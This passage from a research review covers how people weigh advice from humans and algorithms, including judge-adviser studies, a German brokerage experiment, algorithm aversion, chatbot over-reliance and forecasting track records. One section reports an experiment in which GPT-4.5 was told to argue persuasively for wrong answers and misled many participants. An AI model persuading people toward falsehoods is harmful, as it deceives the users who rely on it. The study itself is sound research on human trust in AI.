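Jaquiery's experiments come closer to real behavior. Participants estimated when historical events took place by placing a marker 11 years wide on a timeline, and then saw where an adviser had placed the marker. Jaquiery told them that one adviser would give the best advice he could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but the same program generated both advisers' estimates, with equal accuracy. Before giving a final answer, participants rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive.

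Participants called the second adviser deceptive more often. But even when they had rated his advice honest, they gave it less weight, 0.48 on average compared with 0.67 for the adviser they trusted. Only 17 participants remained after exclusions, although an earlier run of the same design gave the same result. A second experiment, with 46 participants and a new adviser for every question, found a smaller gap, with a weight of 0.55 for a group of helpful advisers and 0.44 for a group in which some might mislead.

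Participants distrusted the suspect adviser mostly when the advice was surprising. When the trusted adviser's date was far from their own, they tended to conclude that they were mistaken themselves and moved nearly all the way to the adviser's date. When the suspect adviser's date was equally far away, they were more likely to call it deceptive and keep their own. This is close to the rule that Dworczak and Smolin derived for an adviser who may not be on the recipient's side, which accepts moderate reports and limits the influence of extreme ones.

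Caution does not explain everything, however. In the experiment with 17 participants, people's first answers were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8. Advice that much more accurate should get a weight of roughly 0.85, but participants gave only 0.67 even to a trusted adviser whose advice seemed honest. Jaquiery also acknowledges that extending the result from advisers who come with a warning to advisers in general is speculation. The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. People favor an estimate because it is theirs, favor it more when they have reasons for it, and become warier of advice when the adviser might have bad motives.

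### What makes people take more advice

Apparent expertise has the best evidence behind it of the cues that recipients use, but it is only as reliable as the label that signals it. Bailey and colleagues warn that people will give too little weight to accurate advice with a poor label and too much to inaccurate advice with an impressive one. Schultze and colleagues report that recipients can tell very good from very bad advice even without any information about the adviser, probably because very bad advice is implausible. This ability is of little help when wrong advice is plausible.

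An adviser's stated confidence is hard to interpret, because people use phrases like "fairly sure" to mean different degrees of certainty. Someone who has dealt with the same adviser many times could learn what that adviser means by them, and should then be able to trust the advice more. Jaquiery tested this in two experiments, one comparing a single adviser with a series of strangers and the other using two advisers who expressed confidence differently. Neither found that familiarity increased trust, though Jaquiery suspects the designs were at fault. Few of the studies that Bailey and colleagues collected measured the adviser's confidence.

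People follow advice more when the question is difficult, and also when nobody can show that the adviser was right. When participants knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they moved their answers 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% of the way on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

The distance between the advice and the recipient's own view has a less straightforward effect. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* found that people who saw several opinions greatly discounted those furthest from their own. Other researchers have found that advice at a middling distance has the most influence: advice close to the recipient's estimate mainly makes her more confident in it, and advice very far away strikes her as incredible. Hütter and Ache tested part of this range by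 asking students to estimate the calories in various dishes and giving them advice that was either close to their own estimate or a few hundred calories away. The distant advice got more weight in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Weight of close advice | Weight of distant advice |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of advice | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| As many opinions as the participant wanted, mostly in agreement | 0.14 | 0.40 |
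| As many opinions as the participant wanted, with realistic disagreement | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Participants who could ask for further opinions also asked for more of them when the first was far from their own estimate, so surprising advice led them to look for evidence, not just hold on to their own opinion. The weights are less reliable. When advice is close to the participant's estimate, the formula's denominator is tiny, and a change of a few calories can produce an extreme value. Hütter and Ache removed these outliers. If they are kept, the difference reverses in the first and third experiments.

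Advice on a real decision usually comes with an argument, and people may respond to that differently than to a bare number. For *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) scripted investment advice with real financial advisers and had actors record it on video. Some videos recommended cheap, diversified index funds, and others recommended picking promising industries. In 2012 they showed one or the other to people from the Boston area whose views on investing they already knew. Participants rated advice about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale when it contradicted those views. The advice still affected which fund they picked, a choice they made knowing that one participant could win $3,000 invested in the fund they chose. Among people who initially favored picking stocks, the share choosing an index fund was about 58 percentage points higher after the index-fund video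 than after the other one.

These participants seemed open to advice, but those who were more open did not always use it better. People who knew a lot about finance moved toward index funds after watching the video that favored them, but did not move after watching the other video. Most academic research on ordinary investors would support that response. People who knew little about finance moved about equally far toward whichever option their video favored, so they had high uptake but little discrimination, in the terms used earlier. Participants who were confident in their financial knowledge gave less weight to the advice.

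Participants also moved further toward the advice of actors who said they received a flat fee than toward the advice of actors who said they worked on commission. The effect was stronger among people with little financial knowledge, perhaps because they realized they could judge the adviser's motives better than the advice.

Other cues have nothing to do with competence or motive. *Birds of a Feather* (Stolper and Walter, 2019) studied nearly 2,400 meetings between financial advisers and clients, and found that clients were more likely to follow an adviser who resembled them. The likelihood averaged 66% when the two shared none of four characteristics (gender, age group, marital status and having children) and 79% when they shared all four. Resemblance mattered less when the client was better informed or had known the adviser for a long time.

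### Free advice at a German brokerage

The clients in those meetings were already talking to an adviser. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) describes an offer of advice to customers who mostly made their own decisions. In 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages chose about 8,000 active customers at random, wrote to offer them free advice, and telephoned those who did not reply. For each customer who accepted, a computer program worked out a better portfolio, taking account of how much risk the customer wanted, and an adviser explained it. The brokerage charged no commissions on the trades and did not push products that would earn it more.

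About 5% accepted the offer of advice. LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* cites a 2010 draft of the study, which puts the number at 385 out of 8,195. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), Bhattacharya and colleagues' summary of their experiment, reports that most of those who accepted did not follow the recommendations at all. More than a third acted against them, buying securities the adviser had not recommended and selling ones he had told them to keep.

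The customers would have done better to follow the advice. According to LeCompte, the recommended portfolios returned an average of 24.8% between the offer and March 2010, with a standard deviation of 9.6%, while the portfolios the customers had held before the offer returned 21.2%, with a standard deviation of 15.0%. Following the advice would have earned about €360 more on every €10,000, with roughly a third less volatility. Both returns were unusually high because stock markets were recovering from a crash, and a gap of a few points over such a short period could be luck. The lower volatility is better evidence for the advice, because spreading money more widely should reduce volatility. The recommendations would have cut German shares from 52% of the customers' portfolios to 31%.

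The experiment did not measure egocentric discounting directly, because customers can ignore advice out of laziness as well as conviction. Following the advice in full took effort, since it meant replacing three quarters of a portfolio on average. But these customers had already been replacing 70% of their holdings every year, and laziness does not explain why people would trade against their adviser's recommendations.

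Distrust is a more likely reason. The customers had just been through a financial crisis, and many investors who take professional advice end up worse off because their advisers earn commissions. The brokerage had removed that conflict of interest, but its customers could not check this. They also could not easily have found out later whether the advice had served them well. *How to Make the Market for Financial Advice Work* (Hackethal and Inderst, 2012) notes that most German financial institutions did not tell retail customers what return their portfolios had earned or how much risk they had taken. A customer with little financial knowledge has to judge advice by its results, which she cannot do without these figures.

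The customers who accepted the offer tended to be older, wealthier and more knowledgeable about finance than the rest. The customers whose investments had done worst had the most to gain from the advice but were the least likely to accept it.

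## How people treat advice from algorithms

The advice that the German brokerage's customers ignored came from a computer program, although a human adviser explained it to them. The experiment could not show whether any customers ignored the advice because it came from a program. Other researchers have studied that question by comparing how people respond to advice from people and from algorithms, which can be anything from a formula with five inputs to a chatbot. Some found algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Others found algorithm appreciation, which means giving it more weight for that reason.

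### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting such things as which students would do well and which prisoners would violate parole. The experts read each file and formed an overall judgment, while the formulas combined a few facts from the file by a fixed rule. The formulas predicted better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, experts and formulas did about equally well. Someone who must choose between them and can't check either should therefore usually choose the formula.

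Many experts would not use formulas, objecting that they dehumanize people, cannot learn and overlook what is special about an individual. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, collected these explanations and noted that most rested on anecdote. The reluctance lasted for decades. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. It also cites a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight.

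### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of the five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. For each real former applicant, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true result next to their own prediction, the model's or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay in ten further cases, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

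The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average and participants' by 27, so participants would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38 by relying on the model. But people who had seen the model's results chose it much less often than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and human results saw the model do better, and they also tended to avoid it. The same happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors on that task were only about half as large as theirs.

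Answering "50" for every student, with no information about them, would miss by about 25 percentiles on average, and the admissions model did only slightly better. Participants were right to lose confidence in it, but they were mistaken to bet on their own predictions instead, which were less accurate than answering "50" every time.

Part of this could be egocentric discounting, because the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered a choice between the model and a stranger who had done the task earlier. Participants bet on the model more often than when it competed with their own forecasts, but seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no results and 2.86 among those who had seen the model's results. Average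 confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no results and 2.79 among those who had seen the stranger's results. Participants therefore lost confidence in the stranger too, but they were still harsher on the model, because the stranger's mistakes were larger.

### Letting people change the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested a cheap remedy. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a math test and learned beforehand that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or rely on their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A later experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much they could adjust:

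| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

A change of two percentiles does little to correct a model that misses by 17.5. Participants seem to have wanted some control over the forecast, whether or not it made much difference. More control could do harm. In the airline task, 77% chose the model when they could completely overrule half of its forecasts, but this group predicted no better than people who could not change the forecasts.

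One group in the math experiment saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, as people usually can with advice. Their own forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had not seen them. That gap is 56% smaller, a somewhat larger shift than the 48% that people typically move toward an expert's advice. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because these participants saw the model's forecast before making their own and so had no first estimate to defend.

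The remedy does not always work. *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control* repeated the test and only partly confirmed the result. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that letting people customize a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it, and that experience with such aids lowered it.

### Aversion and appreciation

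Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Lay people in their experiments gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

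The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the admissions experiment, participants who had neither practised nor seen any results rated their confidence at 3.04 on average for the model and 2.70 for themselves. In both sets of findings, then, people started out with a fairly high opinion of algorithms.

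*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 comparisons from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to look for a rule that would cover both results. Its measure of preference, d, is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition failed, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis because they want someone to recognize their particular circumstances.

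The condition about capability is not very surprising, since thinking that AI is better at a task is already close to preferring it. But it fits a finding from the admissions experiments, where most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. This suggests that an algorithm has to seem better than a person, not just as good, to be chosen. The condition about personal treatment adds a factor that accuracy cannot explain, since a patient may believe that a program diagnoses most people better than a doctor and still think that her own case is different.

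Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons from two decades of research on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was stronger in areas such as transportation and public safety than in business, and weaker in more realistic studies. It also shrank over time, almost to zero in the most recent years. Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses, whereas the review by Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. People's attitudes toward "AI" evidently depend a good deal on what researchers show and ask them.

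Neither average shows whether people were right to prefer what they did. Studies of how to reduce aversion have the same problem. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and by 0.55 when they changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm. The review recommends further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that people used an algorithm more when it was labelled as one that learns. Any of these changes could make people accept a bad algorithm as readily as a good one.

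### Chatbots and "I don't know"

Unlike a formula that produces a number, a chatbot gives a fluent answer to almost any question, including questions about things the user knows nothing about. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having such an answer available stops people from admitting they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong.

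Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult the model. In a repeat that used recorded answers from the same model, the rates were 44% and 3%. Showing the answer automatically, rather than on request, had much the same effect. With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

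Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With these incentives, people with AI gave more correct answers, and in two of the experiments they declined more often, but they still declined far less than people without AI. In the second experiment, paid participants without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, while those with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. At those rates, a person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

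Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot is normally right about films has good reason to believe it about the turtle. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people behave the same way when the AI is usually correct. Newer models also often answered most of the six questions correctly. Still, people in the experiments rarely noticed wrong answers, even when noticing would have earned them money.

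### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice after being misled several times, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

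The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

| Last question | Correct answer shown after each conversation? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
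|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants received feedback, they trusted the bad assistant less than the good one, but many who were unsure still followed the bad assistant after it had just misled them four times. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

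Participants were somewhat able to detect false arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on questions they felt confident about, participants without feedback accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But they did not carry their doubts over to the next question. When the assistant gave an answer without arguing for it, participants accepted right and wrong answers about equally often, so the conversation seems to have helped them spot errors.

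These conditions were harsher than most people face because the adviser had been told to defend falsehoods, although the instructions warned participants that it might not always be correct. But the feedback was unusually immediate and unambiguous. People who follow a chatbot's career advice may wait years for a result, and even then they will not know what would have happened otherwise.

### An adviser that sometimes says nothing

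A chatbot that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would leave people fewer false answers to detect, and it might also change how they treat the answers it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the second effect with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several bad ones. The AI always recommended a good option, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well. The AI advised one group every time. The other group was told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions.

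On the last two decisions, when both groups received advice, the effect depended on how much participants thought they knew about finance:

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| The rest | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The drop among less confident participants could be chance, but the difference between their response and that of confident participants probably is not. Among confident participants, occasional silence from the AI did more to prevent a decline in acceptance than to increase it. When their first choice was bad, those who always got advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes stayed silent accepted 61% and then 67%. The responses depended on how skilled participants thought they were, not on how well they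 actually chose.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because confident participants found the tasks less tiring when the AI sometimes stayed silent. In their analysis, however, mental effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The experiment also cannot show whether silence helps people tell good advice from bad, since the advice was always good and the researchers chose the silent decisions at random. In practice, an adviser that stays silent when it is unsure would be more accurate when it speaks, and people would have reason to follow it more.

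### People and AI deciding together

It is easier to see how well people tell good advice from bad when researchers know how well people and the AI each do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

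One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A person with no idea when to trust the AI would also score 69% on the hotel reviews by following it on a random 78% of them and using her own judgment on the rest. On the birds, this method would score between 73% and 81% whatever the proportion, so people who scored 90% must have known something about which identifications to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on help with it. If so, people will be worst at telling good advice from bad on the questions where they most need advice.

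The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's far more capable systems. The hotel reviews are now the more relevant example, because there are fewer tasks on which an ordinary person can expect to outperform AI. Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. In the others, they did 0.17 worse. The difference is uncertain, and it may have another cause, because none of the studies varied only the feedback.

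### One failure or two

There is some evidence that some people reject algorithms and others obey them, as we would expect if aversion and over-reliance were separate traits. In the finance experiment, participants who thought themselves skilled accepted 38% of the advice from an AI that always advised, while the rest accepted 73%, although all the advice was good. The need for personal treatment also makes people resist AI more on some subjects than on others.

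People begin with fairly high trust in an algorithm and lower it when they see mistakes. This explains, as willingness does not, why people rejected a model that had just beaten them and followed a chatbot that had just misled them four times. People could see the admissions model's mistakes, so they left it for something worse. The chatbot's mistakes were larger, but without feedback nobody could see them. In both cases people reacted to the errors they could see, when they should have asked how often the algorithm was wrong compared with the alternative. On this account, aversion and over-reliance are mostly the same failure to tell good algorithms from bad ones. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments did not give the same people both a good formula and a bad chatbot.

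Making people more willing to accept advice does not repair that failure. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers who were other participants. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time, people accepted advice at these rates:

| Adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if half the advice is right |
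|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 58% |

People followed more right advice from the AI than from the less persuasive adviser, but they also followed much more wrong advice from it, so they made better decisions with the less persuasive adviser. The difference between the two rows in how well people told right advice from wrong could be due to chance.

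Feedback is the most promising remedy in these experiments. It worked when the assistant had been wrong every time, but it is much less reliable when the adviser and the recipient are both often wrong and one is only somewhat better. In the admissions experiment, participants who saw both their own results and the model's learned the right answer after each of the 15 practice cases. Most of them saw the model do better, but many still bet on their own predictions.

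## How far a track record can replace checking: forecasting

Forecasters can get feedback on far more cases than the 15 practice cases in the admissions experiment, because they eventually find out whether each event they forecast happened. Someone who cannot follow a meteorologist's reasoning can still count how often it rained after the meteorologist predicted rain. If the forecasts have been accurate so far, that person can trust the next one without understanding it. How much trust the record justifies depends on its length and on whether the next question resembles the earlier ones.

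### Scoring probabilities

A single result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain. Over many days, though, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 20% of those given a 20% chance, and so on. A forecaster whose probabilities match the results in this way is calibrated.

The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

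Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose it rains on four days out of ten, and an outdoor event organizer decides each morning whether to rent a tent for $30. Without a tent, rain costs her $100, so she should rent whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. If she never rents, she loses $400 over the ten days.

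| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Organizer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% every day | Yes | 0.24 | $300 |
| 80% on five days, four of them wet, and 0% on the rest | Yes | 0.08 | $150 |
| 100% on the same five days and 0% on the rest | No | 0.10 | $150 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell wet days from dry ones, so the organizer rents a tent every day. The third picks out the same days as the second but overstates the certainty. The overstatement does no harm when a tent costs $30. If a tent cost $90, the organizer would rent one on all five days and pay $450, which is $50 more than she would have lost without a tent.

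The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the forecaster reports p. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 if they report 100%. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has no reason to exaggerate, unlike the mechanic who wanted the car owner to spend more.

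### How long a record has to be

Suppose an adviser is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the recipient on 70%. The recipient wants a test that would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if they were equally good, and would detect the real difference 80% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, the number of questions both must answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

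The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term is the variance of the difference between the adviser's and the recipient's scores on one question. Over 290 questions, the adviser would get about 232 right and the recipient about 203, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations.

The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Adviser right | Recipient right | Resolved cases needed |
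|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | 70% | about 1,250 |
| 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |

A minister who makes ten comparable decisions a year would need 29 years to collect 290 cases, even if every result were clear. The last row applies where mistakes are rare but disastrous. The adviser in that row makes half as many mistakes as the recipient, but showing this takes thousands of cases. Somewhat fewer cases are needed when the adviser and recipient tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 cases are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 70%.

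A recipient can use a track record before it is statistically significant. If she has nothing else to go on, she should favor whoever has done better so far. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time and the recipient 70%. After 20 questions, the adviser will be ahead in about 71% of cases, level in 11% and behind in 18%. A short record is therefore better than none, but a recipient who relies on it will quite often favor the wrong person.

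When one forecaster is much better than another, it takes fewer forecasts to show it. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that Samaya's AI beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. If each side were equally likely to win, the AI would win at least 40 times in only about one of every 84,000 such tests. But this calculation assumes the 50 results are independent, and one surprise in the economy can push many companies' earnings the same way. The number of wins also does not show whether the AI won by enough to matter to an investor.

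### Companies that overrule their software

Sales forecasters have many cases. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software forecast demand, and staff could change the forecast before the company used it. They changed 75% of the forecasts on average. The food company's staff changed 91%, and the retailer's only about 8%, perhaps because four people had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

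Excluding the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, probably because staff made them when they had information the software lacked, such as news of a coming promotion. Small changes achieved little and sometimes made the forecast worse. Staff also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, and more than a third of their upward changes went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that allowing only downward changes would have reduced the error by over 20 points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, gives a fuller analysis.

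The staff were therefore right to overrule the software sometimes, but they did it far too often. They could have learned from their own records which changes to stop making. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their company recorded the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that staff made many of the smallest changes just to show they were doing their job.

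The retailer's record was misleading in a different way. When staff raised its forecasts, their changes increased the average error from 32% to 65%. Those figures make their judgment look worse than it was, because they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately more than they expected to sell. Anyone relying on a track record needs to know what the forecaster was trying to estimate.

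### Labels and records

Without a track record, people rely on labels. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), asked participants to forecast stock prices and then gave them identical advice, telling some that it came from a human expert and others from a statistical method. Those told it was statistical discounted it much more heavily. In a second experiment, everyone received advice from two sources. The label made no difference when both sources shared it, but when one was labelled an expert and the other a statistical method, participants gave much more weight to the expert. Logg and colleagues later found the opposite preference among lay people.

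Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), tested whether experience changes how people respond to advice labeled as coming from an "algorithm" or an "expert". Their 87 participants played managers of a flood protection organization and predicted a river's level in ten rounds. Each round followed the usual judge-adviser steps, but participants also saw their adviser's average past error and learned the actual level afterward. The advice was identical under both labels. It was badly wrong in the first round, when participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but good in the other nine.

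After the bad forecast, participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, contrary to what Dietvorst's experiments on visible errors would suggest. Between the second round and the last, the weight they gave the algorithm rose by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert. This is weak evidence, because there were few participants and the result was significant at the 5% level in only one of two analyses. Even with a track record on the screen, participants gave the advice an average weight of only about 0.36. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers' formula counted moving away from the advice as following it.

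### Accurate forecasts that officials did not use

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock responded by collecting forecasts and scoring them. From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to produce the best probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained its volunteers, put them in teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

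US intelligence also set up a prediction market on its classified network in 2010. Participants used points to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a North Korean nuclear test trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of a test. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, which were more accurate than traditional intelligence reports.

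The main comparison shows that traditional reports are so hard to score that a recipient could hardly build a track record from them. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 high-quality reports and put matching questions to the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were off by 0.30 on average and the readers' estimates by 0.42. But on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. The readers had also written down their own forecasts first, and a critic who reanalyzed the data found a correlation of 0.52 between those forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The comparison is therefore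 weak evidence that crowds beat analysts.

The tournament's results are also easy to overstate. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, it is a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure comes from comparing the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with the intelligence community's prediction market, and part of the gap came from differences in how the two combined forecasts.

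Even so, the market supplied numbers that anyone could score, and officials hardly used them. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market in its whole lifetime. Its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people from across the national security services who knew the market or the tournament, asked them how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied:

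| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Officials' incentives explain much of the first row. The third row is a failure of the track record itself, because many of the people who could have relied on it did not know about it. One analyst, who had thought the participants were bored colleagues without a real job, said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all".

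A better record would not have overcome the lack of interest. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The event organizer puts up a tent if the chance of rain is above 30%, but a president choosing between sanctions and negotiations has no such threshold.

When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd's probability in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of how the method worked, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were. One thought it crucial to collect the forecasters' reasons. Few interviewees named lack of transparency as an obstacle, but these answers suggest that officials may still mind advice they cannot follow.

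The comparison of reports and market gives some support to that wish. After reading a report, the five analysts could revise their own forecasts. When they moved toward the report's forecast, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. When they moved away from it, they became more accurate 32 times out of 37. They may have known about later events, but they also seem to have learned something from the report's analysis that its forecast missed. They could not have learned this from a probability alone.

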